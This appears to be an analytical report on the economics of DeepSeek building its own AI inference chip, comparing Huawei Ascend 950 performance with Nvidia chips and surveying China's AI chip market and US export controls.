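Arithmetic capacity is the easiest thing to give up, because cutting it slowed decode only moderately in the simulations by Zhang and colleagues. A decode chip could therefore use smaller dies, which have better yields, or an older process that more foundries can run, though an older process uses more electricity per calculation. Prefill would slow far more, taking nearly twice as long with half the arithmetic capacity.

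Huawei has already tried cheaper memory. Its 950PR and 950DT use the same processor die, but the 950PR probably has memory similar to LPDDR, the kind found in phones, which CXMT can make in large quantities. The 950PR's memory bandwidth is 1.6 TB per second, compared with 4 TB per second for the 950DT. V4-Pro reads about 38 GB per token, so bandwidth limits a single user to about 42 tokens per second on the 950PR, compared with about 105 on the 950DT. That explains why Huawei markets the 950PR for prefill.

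Cheaper memory works better with small models. V4-Flash uses 13 billion weights per token, so even at a full byte per weight, 1.6 TB per second would allow about 120 tokens per second. Liang told investors that DeepSeek's lightweight model ran reliably on gaming graphics cards, which don't use HBM, and could handle most everyday tasks, according to The Information, as relayed in *曝 DeepSeek 确定 75 亿美元第二轮融资* (Yang Liang, 2026). Liang was raising money at the time, but the bandwidth arithmetic makes the claim about gaming cards believable. A chip without HBM could serve Flash while DeepSeek kept Ascend or Nvidia chips for Pro.

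A more radical choice is to keep the weights in memory on the processor die. The American company Groq did this on a 14 nm process, without HBM, and got about 80 TB per second of bandwidth. But each chip holds only 230 MB. V4-Pro's weights take up roughly 870 GB, so they would fill nearly 3,800 such chips. The KV cache would require still more chips, and all of them would need power, cooling and very fast links.

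Stacking memory directly on the processor, as DeepSeek suggested in 2025, would avoid the usual HBM package. China has reasonable access to the tools. Epoch AI finds that US controls don't cover most of the bonding, alignment and polishing machines, although they cover tools for filling the vertical connections with metal. YMTC, a Chinese maker of storage chips, already bonds wafers this way. But an AI processor runs much hotter than a storage chip, and Huawei doesn't plan to stack the processor dies of its Ascend chips until 2030, so stacking would be a risky choice for a first chip.

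### OpenAI's Jalapeño and Anthropic's plans

OpenAI took nine months to get its Jalapeño chip from initial design to tape-out, the fastest schedule DeepSeek could hope to match. That figure leaves out some of the work, and SemiAnalysis counts about 16 months from the team's first hiring in mid-2024 to tape-out. OpenAI expected only a limited number of Jalapeño systems in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). SemiAnalysis expects most of the production to come at the end of 2027, more than three years after hiring began.

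If DeepSeek had started detailed design in July 2026 and kept to OpenAI's pace, it would tape out in April 2027 and reach large volumes around the spring of 2029. These dates are optimistic because DeepSeek was still looking for partners in July.

SemiAnalysis found that the chip produced more output per unit of electricity than any Nvidia, AMD or Google chip it had been able to test. Running DeepSeek R1 for one user, the chip generated over 700 tokens per second without speculative decoding. OpenAI supplied the figures, and SemiAnalysis checked some of the runs in its lab. The tests used older models and fairly short, single exchanges. Nvidia's new Rubin chip, which SemiAnalysis considers the fairer comparison, did about as well per dollar. Still, the result shows that a model developer's first chip can compete with the best GPUs.

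DeepSeek could copy OpenAI's method more easily than it could obtain the same manufacturing and components. Jalapeño uses a 3 nm TSMC process, TSMC's advanced packaging, the newest generation of HBM and Broadcom's networking. The corrected version performs 13.4 PFLOP/s in FP4 and has 15.4 TB per second of memory bandwidth. Huawei's 950DT is a better guide to what Chinese suppliers can deliver, and it performs 2 PFLOP/s and has 4 TB per second. With Chinese suppliers, a DeepSeek chip as well designed as OpenAI's would still be several times slower.

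SemiAnalysis describes Jalapeño as a general inference chip that runs many kinds of model well, which also weakens the argument that a developer gains most by designing a chip closely around its own models. Jalapeño's speed comes largely from short, simple paths between memory and arithmetic units, an approach DeepSeek could use too. A general design would carry less risk if DeepSeek's next models changed.

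Meta and Microsoft also have plenty of money, but SemiAnalysis writes that their AI chip programs have had little success despite starting much earlier than OpenAI's. It adds that first-generation chips usually can't compete. OpenAI, with its strong team and large budget, is therefore an unusual case.

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, is closer to DeepSeek's stage. In early July 2026 it was in talks with Samsung about making a chip but hadn't committed to a design, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip*. Anthropic confirmed the project in August and said it would design the chip together with its future models. Martindale (2026), in *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs*, also names Samsung as the reported manufacturer.

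Anthropic has advantages that DeepSeek lacks. According to Huxiu's *Anthropic进入定制AI芯片研发阶段，三星、微软等成为潜在合作伙伴* (2026), it hired Clive Chan, a core member of the Jalapeño team, to lead its chip development, and Samsung can supply HBM, a 2 nm process and advanced packaging. DeepSeek would have to coordinate separate Chinese suppliers for these, and few engineers in China have recently led development of a chip of this class.

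### T-Head's eight years

Huxiu examines T-Head, Alibaba's chip company, more closely than any other Chinese precedent. Alibaba founded T-Head in 2018 by combining C-Sky, a chip designer with more than ten years of experience, with architects from Alibaba's research institute. T-Head started with nearly 300 people, including specialists in circuit design and verification, but still took almost eight years to reach large-scale shipments.

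That comparison overstates how long a first chip takes. T-Head announced its first AI chip, the Hanguang 800, in 2019, about a year after its founding. Its next major chip, the Yitian 710 of 2021, was a general-purpose server processor. The Zhenwu, its AI accelerator for data centers, followed in 2023. T-Head built several products over those eight years and learned from each, so DeepSeek could have working samples much sooner.

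In other ways T-Head had an easier time. It used TSMC's 12, 7 and 5 nm processes and, according to Huxiu, was not held up by manufacturing restrictions. DeepSeek would have to learn chip design while working with a Chinese foundry that has lower yields. T-Head also had a guaranteed customer in Alibaba's cloud business, which used nearly all of its early output and could rent the chips to thousands of companies. DeepSeek has no cloud business, so it would have to use the chips mostly to serve its own users.

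### How many chips DeepSeek would need

Designing a chip is worthwhile financially only if the savings on each chip eventually cover the fixed cost of the project:

chips needed to break even = fixed cost ÷ saving per chip

Huxiu uses a fixed cost of more than $400 million without giving a source, while a Reuters article carried by CTech puts the typical fixed cost of a competitive AI chip in the billions of dollars. The calculation below uses $400 million and $2 billion. Epoch AI assumes the Ascend 950DT is priced at about $20,000, since no authoritative figure is available.

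The saving per chip is the least certain number. Huxiu cites unnamed industry estimates that a custom chip cuts inference costs by 40% to 60% compared with GPUs. Zhang and colleagues calculated a 12% saving for a simplified decode chip, but that figure leaves out the seller's profit, part of which DeepSeek would save by owning the design. The results are illustrative and assume that DeepSeek's chip is as fast as the Ascend.

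| Saving per chip | Chips needed at a fixed cost of $400 million | Chips needed at a fixed cost of $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $2,400 (12%) | 167,000 | 833,000 |
| $8,000 (40%) | 50,000 | 250,000 |
| $12,000 (60%) | 33,000 | 167,000 |

DeepSeek's saving shrinks quickly if its chip is slower than the Ascend. Suppose the chip costs $12,000 but is 20% slower. DeepSeek then needs 1.25 of its own chips, costing $15,000, to replace one Ascend. The saving per Ascend replaced falls from $8,000 to $5,000, and DeepSeek has to make 100,000 chips instead of 50,000 to recover a fixed cost of $400 million. If the chip is 40% slower, there is no saving.

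DeepSeek's expansion plans give a rough idea of how many chips it could use. The company planned to add about 1 gigawatt of computing capacity, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $7.4 Billion Funding Round at $74 Billion Valuation* (2026). Assuming each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, drew 2 kilowatts, that would power 500,000 chips. But Liang told investors that more than 70% of DeepSeek's computing power went to training and the rest to inference, Yang Liang writes. The same split would leave at most 150,000 chips for inference.

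That would be enough to recover $400 million if the saving was 40% or more, but not $2 billion in any of the cases in the table. The full gigawatt would probably take years, because 500,000 Ascend chips at $20,000 each would cost $10 billion and use a third of Huawei's estimated output for 2026.

Some training also involves inference. Reinforcement learning, the method behind R1's reasoning, requires a model to write huge numbers of practice answers, and an inference chip could do that part of the training. Inference would also take up a larger share of DeepSeek's computing if its user numbers kept growing.

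The formula also leaves out obsolescence, which weakens the case for the chip, and added capacity, which could strengthen it. A chip design becomes outdated, so DeepSeek would have to break even within a few years and then pay for a successor. OpenAI was developing its second generation before the first had reached customers. DeepSeek has had to limit its service for lack of chips, so if its own chip gave it capacity it couldn't otherwise buy, the benefit would include revenue from extra customers as well as the saving on Ascends. But the chip would add capacity only if it used wafers and memory that Huawei wouldn't otherwise have made into Ascends for DeepSeek, which is a reason to choose a design without HBM.

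### DeepSeek's funding and revenue

DeepSeek can afford to try designing its own chip. A $400 million project would take around 5% of the 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) it raised in June, and a $2 billion project would take 27%. Liang put in about 20 billion yuan, Tencent 10 billion, and the battery maker CATL and related funds 5 billion, according to the financial site Jinrongjie's *DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元，计划10月底前完成第二轮融资* (2026). Nearly all the outside investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, and they got no votes in DeepSeek. Liang could therefore commit to a long and uncertain chip project without their approval.

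DeepSeek's revenue would cover much less of the cost. The Information reported that the company took in about 475 million yuan ($70.7 million) in the first seven months of 2026 and made a net loss. A $400 million chip would cost nearly six times that revenue, and a $2 billion chip would cost about 28 times as much.

But sales were rising fast. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* reported the $1 billion rate in September, after a price increase. Annualized revenue is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so this implies about $83 million a month, more than DeepSeek had earned from January to July. At that rate, $400 million would be about five months of revenue. But DeepSeek may not sustain it, and Liang gave investors the figure while raising a second round of 50 billion yuan.

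The second funding round might also help DeepSeek get memory. Funds linked to the chip company GigaDevice and to the city of Hefei were in talks to invest, China Money Network reported. GigaDevice and Hefei's state funds helped to found the memory maker CXMT, whose chips are in high demand. Shared investors could make CXMT more receptive to DeepSeek's orders, though they wouldn't entitle DeepSeek to any HBM.

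### Buyers outside DeepSeek

DeepSeek might recover some or all of the chip's fixed cost by selling it to other companies. Many companies run DeepSeek's open models on their own servers, and Huxiu argues that they could become customers for a chip that runs those models well. If DeepSeek earned $4,000 on each outside sale, selling 100,000 chips would cover a fixed cost of $400 million.

If DeepSeek sold its chips, customers would expect documentation, repairs, spare parts and software that also runs other developers' models. OpenAI has no plans to offer Jalapeño to others because it needs all the chips itself, although The Decoder reported that OpenAI's partner Microsoft was expected to buy 40% of them. DeepSeek would probably also have too few chips for its own service at first. Selling them would also increase its need for HBM.

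DeepSeek could use the popularity of its models more cheaply by licensing its design to a Chinese chip company or cloud provider, which would arrange the manufacturing and support customers. DeepSeek would earn less per chip, but a partner with a large cloud business could provide the steady demand that Alibaba gave T-Head.

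## DeepSeek's service on Huawei chips since July 2026

DeepSeek's own chip would have to beat Huawei's Ascend chips, which DeepSeek could buy instead. When Reuters reported the project in July 2026, outsiders knew little about how well those chips ran DeepSeek's models. Since the end of September, DeepSeek has published much of the software that runs its service on Ascend, along with speeds and revenue per chip.

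### The two versions of the Ascend 950

The 950PR is meant for prefill. The 950DT has the same processor die but faster memory, and is meant for decode and training. Published specifications conflict, partly because Huawei sells each version in several grades. For example, 950DTs can have 36, 32 or 28 working matrix cores. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a speech at Huawei's annual conference, Xu (2025) announced the 950DT with 144 GB of memory. But Huawei's *Atlas 950 SuperPoD Product Specifications* and *Atlas 650E Server Specifications* both list 96 GB per chip and lower speeds. The Atlas 350 card has one 950PR (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator*, 2026).

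| Version | Speed in FP4 | Speed in FP8 | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR, 32 cores | 1.78 PFLOP/s | 0.92 PFLOP/s | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| 950PR, 28 cores (Atlas 350) | 1.56 PFLOP/s | 0.80 PFLOP/s | 112 GB | 1.4 TB/s |
| 950DT as announced in 2025 | 2 PFLOP/s | 1 PFLOP/s | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| 950DT in the Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 1.78 PFLOP/s | 0.92 PFLOP/s | 96 GB | 4 TB/s |
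| 950DT in the Atlas 650E server | 1.56 PFLOP/s | 0.80 PFLOP/s | 96 GB | 4 TB/s |

The 950 already has several features that DeepSeek's engineers asked chip makers for. It calculates directly in FP4 and in FP8 formats with shared power-of-two scales. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports that a separate communication engine moves data between chips without using their compute cores. Each chip in the SuperPoD can send 840 GB per second to others, while DeepSeek's rule for V4-Pro would require only about 150 GB per second at the chip's FP8 speed. The 950 can also read memory in pieces of 128 bytes instead of 512, which should help it read the scattered cache entries that V4 selects.

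### DeepInfer and the Ascend code

On 30 September DeepSeek released Ascend versions of its basic libraries, including the matrix library DeepGEMM, according to Phoenix Technology's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026). On 20 October it released DeepInfer, the framework that runs its models for users, with support for both Nvidia and Ascend chips (TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips*, 2026). DeepInfer spreads a model over many chips and handles speculative decoding. At launch it supported one model, V4.1 Flash.

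DeepSeek published its production code for Ascend on 1 December. Faisal (2026) points out in *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* that the release lacks the system that stores KV caches, the separation of prefill from decode, and load balancing between copies of the model. Outsiders can therefore use the code to test how fast the model runs on Ascend, but not to reproduce the whole service.

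### The two-hour snapshot

DeepSeek published the code along with figures from two hours of live traffic on 950DT machines. The average request contained about 98,000 input tokens. The median time to the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each user then received about 138 tokens per second, according to DeepSeek's announcement.

The chips can handle 98,000 input tokens in 277 milliseconds because they process only a small part of them. People use V4.1 Flash heavily for coding and other agent work, in which the software sends the model the whole conversation again at every step. DeepSeek keeps the KV cache from earlier steps and loads it instead of recalculating it. In the snapshot, 97.2% of input tokens were already in the cache, according to *DeepSeek：昇腾每小时118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通* (Da G Kan Keji, 2026).

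That leaves about 2,760 new tokens in an average request. One Ascend chip processes around 26,000 new tokens per second in prefill, so it takes roughly a tenth of a second to process them. Without the cache, the same chip would take 3.8 seconds to process the whole prompt, although DeepSeek could shorten this by splitting the work among several chips. The 277 milliseconds therefore depend heavily on the cache and on the kind of work users were doing. A user who pasted in a new document of the same length would wait longer.

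Converting the speeds into a cost also requires knowing how many chips produced them. A user who gets 138 tokens per second could be one of eight people sharing a chip, or one of 64. With 64 users at that speed, the chip produces eight times as many tokens as with eight, so each token costs an eighth as much.

DeepSeek partly filled this gap by publishing revenue per chip. An Ascend chip brought in 117.9 yuan (about $17) an hour, while a chip from an unnamed competitor brought in 318.1 yuan. Zhao Yunfan (*DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*, 2026) concludes that the competitor's chip is probably Nvidia's B200 or GB200, because DeepInfer's hardware requirements list that chip generation.

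Both revenue figures are based on an assumed 80% load and DeepSeek's off-peak prices, even though the two hours fell in its peak period, when it charges twice as much. At peak prices, the Ascend figure would be 235.8 yuan. The ratio between the two chips is more useful than either amount because it stays the same if DeepSeek changes all its prices by the same proportion. By this ratio, one Ascend chip does about 37% of the work of the Nvidia chip.

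### How the gap changes with the number of users

The repository also contains charts of decode speed on both kinds of chip. TMTPost's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍* (2026), a contributed commentary, gives approximate speeds read off these charts. In each test, 64 chips shared the model's experts, and each user's text was about 130,000 tokens long.

| Users per chip | Ascend 950DT, tokens per second per chip | Nvidia B200, tokens per second per chip | Ascend relative to B200 | Ascend speed for each user |
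|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% | 338 |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 65% | 213 |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% | 131 |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% | 39 |

With eight users, the two chips are almost equally fast, even though the B200 has twice the memory bandwidth. With so few users, both chips probably spend much of each step on fixed delays, such as waiting for messages from other chips. This explanation is more likely than the commentary's, which credits software that reduces memory traffic on the Huawei chip. The B200 can use similar methods, and if memory were the only limit, its extra bandwidth should still make it twice as fast.

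Huawei's Ascend chip nearly matches the B200 when each chip serves eight users, but this matters little commercially because serving so few users per chip is very expensive. The live speed of 138 tokens per second is closest to the speed measured in the 64-user test, which suggests that DeepSeek was serving somewhat fewer than 64 users per chip. DeepSeek hasn't published the number, and the live requests were shorter than those in the test. If the estimate is right, an Ascend chip was decoding at a little under half the speed of a B200.

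In the same charts, Ascend's prefill speed is about 37% of the B200's. Its rated FP8 speed is 18% to 20% of the B200's, depending on the grade, so DeepSeek achieves a larger share of the rated speed on Ascend than on the B200. Zhao Yunfan reports that DeepSeek's latest code uses 98.5% of Ascend's computing capacity during V4's attention calculation in prefill. A chip designed by DeepSeek could hardly do that calculation more efficiently, so speeding it up would require more arithmetic units or a model that does less arithmetic.

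### What an hour of Ascend costs

DeepSeek hasn't disclosed what it pays per chip. *DeepSeek开源昇腾代码 国产算力迈入经济性时代* (CFi.CN, 2026) summarizes a broker's note that puts the monthly rent at 90,000 yuan for a 950DT machine and 335,000 yuan for a B200 machine. (The summary mistakenly calls the 117.9 yuan a cost.) If both machines have eight chips, Ascend costs 27% as much to rent and earns 37% as much. It would be better value in China, where Nvidia's chips are scarce and expensive.

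Analysts at the research firm Bernstein reached a similar conclusion, according to Kuai Keji's *CUDA护城河被华为+DeepSeek干掉一半* (2026). They estimated that GB200s cost three times as much in China as in the US. At 60% utilization, a group of Ascend chips would recover its purchase price in 11.4 months and earn a gross margin of 80%, while a group of GB200s would take 18 months to recover its price.

The 80% margin is consistent with the rental figure. At 60% load, an Ascend chip would earn about 88 yuan an hour, which leaves about 18 yuan for costs, close to the rent of about 15 yuan an hour. The payback time is harder to explain. At that margin, 11.4 months of earnings would pay for hardware worth about 590,000 yuan per chip, but an owner renting out the chip would need more than four years to earn that much. Bernstein therefore probably assumed a much higher hardware price than the rent implies.

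At 64 users per chip, the 950DT produces about 30 million tokens an hour in decode. If renting the chip costs 15 yuan an hour, the hardware cost is about half a yuan (7 cents) per million tokens. That is a rough target for DeepSeek's own chip, which would have to cost less per token even with its design costs included.

Electricity use may be the easiest thing to improve. A SuperPoD cabinet draws about 100 kW for 64 chips, or 1.6 kW per chip, while Shan and colleagues assume 2.17 kW for a B200, including its share of the data center's power. At the decode speeds above, the Ascend would use 1.5 to 2 times as much electricity per token as the B200, and the true gap would be larger because Huawei's figure leaves out the data center. A decode chip with fewer arithmetic units could use somewhat less electricity, but its transistors would be no more efficient if SMIC made it on the same process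 as the Ascend.

### Outside measurements

All the Ascend speeds above come from DeepSeek. The best independent comparisons of V4 on different hardware are by SemiAnalysis, whose published results cover Nvidia and AMD chips. Shan and colleagues wrote in June that they also had Huawei results and planned to publish a comparison with Nvidia's H200 and B200 under the same test conditions. They published an analysis of how sixteen 950DT chips shared the work of running V4. It showed that Huawei's software ran some calculations at the same time as others, but it didn't compare the chip's speed with Nvidia's.

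Only Nvidia's software and Huawei's software for its Ascend chips could run V4 properly on the day of its release, and part of DeepSeek's own service ran on Huawei chips from that day. On AMD's MI355X, each user at first got only one or two tokens per second. Within 26 days, AMD's engineers made V4 run more than 100 times faster on the chip, mostly by replacing slow general-purpose code. A new DeepSeek chip could also go through a period when its measured speed depends mainly on unfinished software.

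SemiAnalysis has since continued testing V4-Pro. One set of tests, shown in its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 1.6T · GPU 对比*, uses fixed prompts of about 8,000 tokens. SemiAnalysis also replays real coding sessions, in which the chips can load most of each request from the cache.

| Test | Chip | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second per chip | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | Nvidia GB300 | 47 | 10,332 | $0.07 |
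| Fixed prompts | AMD MI355X | 47 | 1,389 | $0.29 |
| Fixed prompts | Nvidia GB300 | 116 | 4,599 | $0.16 |
| Fixed prompts | AMD MI355X | 116 | 262 | $1.60 |
| Coding sessions | Nvidia GB300 | 96 | 63,340 | $0.01 |
| Coding sessions | Nvidia B200 | 96 | 42,233 | $0.01 |
| Coding sessions | Nvidia B200 | 159 | 7,947 | $0.06 |

When each user's speed rose from 96 to 159 tokens per second, the B200's total output fell to about a fifth, so each token cost about five times as much. The costs in the table are rounded to whole cents. The GB300 handled many times more tokens in the coding sessions than with fixed prompts, probably mostly because of caching. DeepSeek's snapshot can't be compared with any row of this table because it covers the smaller Flash model and a different mix of requests.

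Huawei's Ascend chips have improved a lot since 2025, when DeepSeek's researchers reportedly put the older 910C at about 60% of an H100's inference performance. The 950DT's percentage is lower, at 36% to 47% with 64 or more users per chip, because it is measured against the B200, which is much faster than the H100.

### Prices since July

In April DeepSeek promised to cut V4-Pro's price sharply once Ascend 950 supernodes arrived in large numbers, and in May it made its launch discount permanent. It is unclear whether a further cut followed, but the known changes after July were increases. DeepSeek had raised prices by September and now charges double at busy times. Peak pricing encourages customers to move work to quieter hours, which suggests DeepSeek still doesn't have enough chips for its busiest periods.

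The December figures cover only Flash, so they don't settle the question. DeepSeek charges 1 yuan per million new input tokens and 0.02 yuan per million cached ones during off-peak hours. Pro needs several times as many chips as Flash, and DeepSeek has published no comparable figures for Pro on Ascend.

### Whether DeepSeek still needs its own chip

Ascend's results weaken the argument that DeepSeek needs its own chip for performance. DeepSeek can now run a heavily used model on Chinese hardware at a good speed and apparently at a high margin, and Huawei already provides many of the features DeepSeek's engineers wanted. A source told Phoenix Technology that working with Ascend and other Chinese chips was a priority for DeepSeek in 2026. DeepSeek may also use Ascend chips for training. DigiTimes' *News tagged Ascend* (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on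 the Ascend 950 in 2027, while Zhao Yunfan's sources expect it to use the generation after that.

Huawei will also have faster chips by the time DeepSeek's is ready. Kuai Keji expects the Ascend 960, with twice the 950's speed and memory bandwidth, in early 2027. Xu's plan puts the Ascend 970 in late 2028 and implies at least 12 TB per second of memory bandwidth. Even if DeepSeek moves as fast as OpenAI, its chip would reach large volumes only after the 970's planned release. Huawei could miss its dates, though, if SMIC can't make the chips.

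At 118 yuan an hour, one Ascend chip would earn about $150,000 a year, so some 6,700 chips could produce the $1 billion in annual revenue that DeepSeek reported in September. The real number must be higher, because DeepSeek also serves free users and runs Pro, and its chips aren't 80% loaded all night. But the lowest break-even estimate for a custom chip was 33,000 chips. To reach that, DeepSeek would need much more demand or would have to use the chip to generate practice answers in training as well.

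DeepInfer could make it easier to add another chip. Its scheduling and request handling already work with two very different processors, and DeepSeek could probably keep most of that code for a third. The lower-level libraries would take more work. DeepSeek had a lot of help from Huawei's engineers in producing separate versions for Ascend, and would have to do Huawei's share of that work itself for its own chip.

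Easier software makes a chip project cheaper but doesn't give DeepSeek a reason to start one. The best remaining reasons are to get more chips than Huawei can supply, use less electricity, and bargain for better prices. On performance alone, the project looks less urgent after the December figures than it did in July.

A large, multi-year order for the Ascend 960 would suggest that DeepSeek no longer sees much need for its own chip, especially if it also stopped hiring chip designers. If DeepInfer or DeepSeek's compilers gained code for a processor that no company sells, that would be strong evidence that the project was continuing. Support for an existing chip, such as one of Cambricon's, would show only that the software is easy to port. It would also help to know what DeepSeek pays for each Ascend and how many it can get. If DeepSeek kept working on its own design after Ascends became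 plentiful, a chip shortage could no longer be the main reason for the project.

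## China's AI chip market and the move away from Nvidia

DeepSeek's chip would enter a market that Nvidia once dominated and has now almost left. Jensen Huang told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the export controls, according to *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). In November 2026 Nvidia stopped shipping even the data-center chips that Washington had licensed for sale there. At first Nvidia lost sales mainly because of US rules, but since 2025 Beijing has turned away chips that Washington was willing to let Nvidia sell.

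### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the US government stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to stay within export limits. It reversed that decision in the summer, but the Chinese government then blocked imports of the chip, according to Invezz's *Huawei Ascend 950 chip demand surges after DeepSeek V4 launch*.

After meeting Chinese leader Xi Jinping later that year, President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much more powerful chip. The US began reviewing export applications individually in January 2026. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and Nvidia had to bring the chips into the United States first so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*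 (2026).

The approvals produced few deliveries. By late April no H200 had reached China under the arrangement, and Beijing was pressing companies to buy Chinese chips instead. Several large internet companies later obtained about 10,000 H200s each. But in early November around 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing wouldn't approve imports on that scale, Reuters reported.

An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100 and mainly adds memory, so those 600,000 chips have about two thirds of the computing power of everything Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. Beijing was keeping them out while DeepSeek was charging double at busy times. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China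 after Huang's exit* (2026). Beijing may also have been holding out for better terms, but either aim meant giving up a lot of computing power.

On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and then its interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips there in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2.1% of its revenue as calculated in *黃仁勳一走風向就變了！代理執行長證實：輝達H200停止銷往中國* (黃, 2026). Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the H200 sales, had resigned on 12 November and returned as chief executive on 23 November, according to *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (Xinhua, 2026). Nvidia doesn't appear to have resumed shipments since.

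### Market size and shares

In July 2026, Reuters put China's AI chip market at $50 billion and Huawei's share at around half, without naming a forecaster. Semafor presented the 50% share as a forecast for 2026. The market research firm IDC later published a lower figure for Huawei. It had 28% of the market for data-center AI chips in the first half of 2026, while Nvidia still had 34%, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

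*1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), by the investment firm AdValorem, gives more of IDC's numbers, which it takes from Reuters. IDC counts GPUs separately from chips built only for AI, such as Ascend. Huawei, Alibaba's T-Head, Baidu's chip company Kunlunxin, and Cambricon together sold 95% of the 1.016 million non-GPU chips. Subtracting Huawei's chips leaves about 393,000 for the other three.

| Seller | Chips shipped in China, January to June 2026 | Share |
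|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon together | about 393,000 | about 20% |
| All others, mostly makers of GPUs | about 365,000 | about 18% |
| Total | 2,008,000 | 100% |

Huawei could still reach half of the market by value over the full year, because it planned to ship most of its Ascend 950 chips in the second half. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026. To earn $25 billion from them, Huawei would need an average price of about $16,700. That is possible but looks high, because Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for the 950DT, the version with the fastest memory, and half of the chips are 950PRs.

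Nvidia's 34% share is also hard to interpret. Its shipments had fallen 44% in a year, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026), but 678,000 chips is still a lot when Beijing had blocked the H20 and the H200 had barely arrived. Many of the chips were probably weaker models or came from earlier stock. If so, Nvidia's share of the computing power sold was lower than its share of the chips. Even so, Richard Windsor was wrong about sales at the time when he told Reuters in July that Nvidia was "at zero in China", though by November his claim fairly described Nvidia's own sales forecast.

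Reuters also wrote that Huawei's hold on the market was weakening as Alibaba and Baidu gained share, but IDC's numbers don't show this for the first half of the year. Huawei's shipments rose 86%, while shipments of all non-GPU chips rose about 80%, so its share of that group grew slightly. The Chinese companies were mostly taking sales from Nvidia rather than from each other. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported a forecast that the two companies would dominate the market for AI servers.

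Alibaba and Baidu have some guaranteed demand because they can use their chips in their own cloud services, while Cambricon depends on selling to other companies.

DeepSeek's own needs would hardly change these market shares. If China buys about four million AI chips a year, the 150,000 that DeepSeek might use for inference after its planned expansion would be less than 4% of one year's sales, and DeepSeek would probably install them over several years. To become a significant seller, it would have to persuade other companies to use its chip.

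Zhipu, the Beijing company behind the GLM models, is also considering custom processors. The Information reported in July that it was in early talks with Chinese chip-design companies. Chen links the talks to a sharp rise in the tokens Zhipu processes each day. Zhipu may plan to rely more on an outside designer than DeepSeek, which has been hiring its own chip engineers. If both go ahead, they will compete for the same design companies and later for the same factories.

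### Nvidia's remaining business with Chinese companies

Nvidia isn't currently shipping data-center chips to China, so a DeepSeek chip can't take direct sales from it there. Nvidia earns much more from data centers outside China, especially in Southeast Asia, that buy its chips and rent them to Chinese companies over the internet.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts this business. It requires a license for advanced chips that a data center will use to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 15,840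 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips of similar arithmetic speed, which is nearly three times the limit.

Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk that buyers will pass the chips on, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

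Washington's rule threatens far more of Nvidia's revenue than DeepSeek's project does. The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, Technopolis News reports. Even the lower figure is more than four times what Nvidia would have earned in a year from licensed sales to China at the latest quarter's rate. Kress said that orders from other customers would make up for the loss.

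Chinese developers rent these chips largely for training, which DeepSeek's inference chip wouldn't do. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, got most of its Nvidia computing power from data centers abroad and used it to train Kimi K3, according to *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026), which summarizes reporting by The Information. After the rule, Moonshot dropped a planned $150 million deal to rent Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained on Blackwell-generation hardware.

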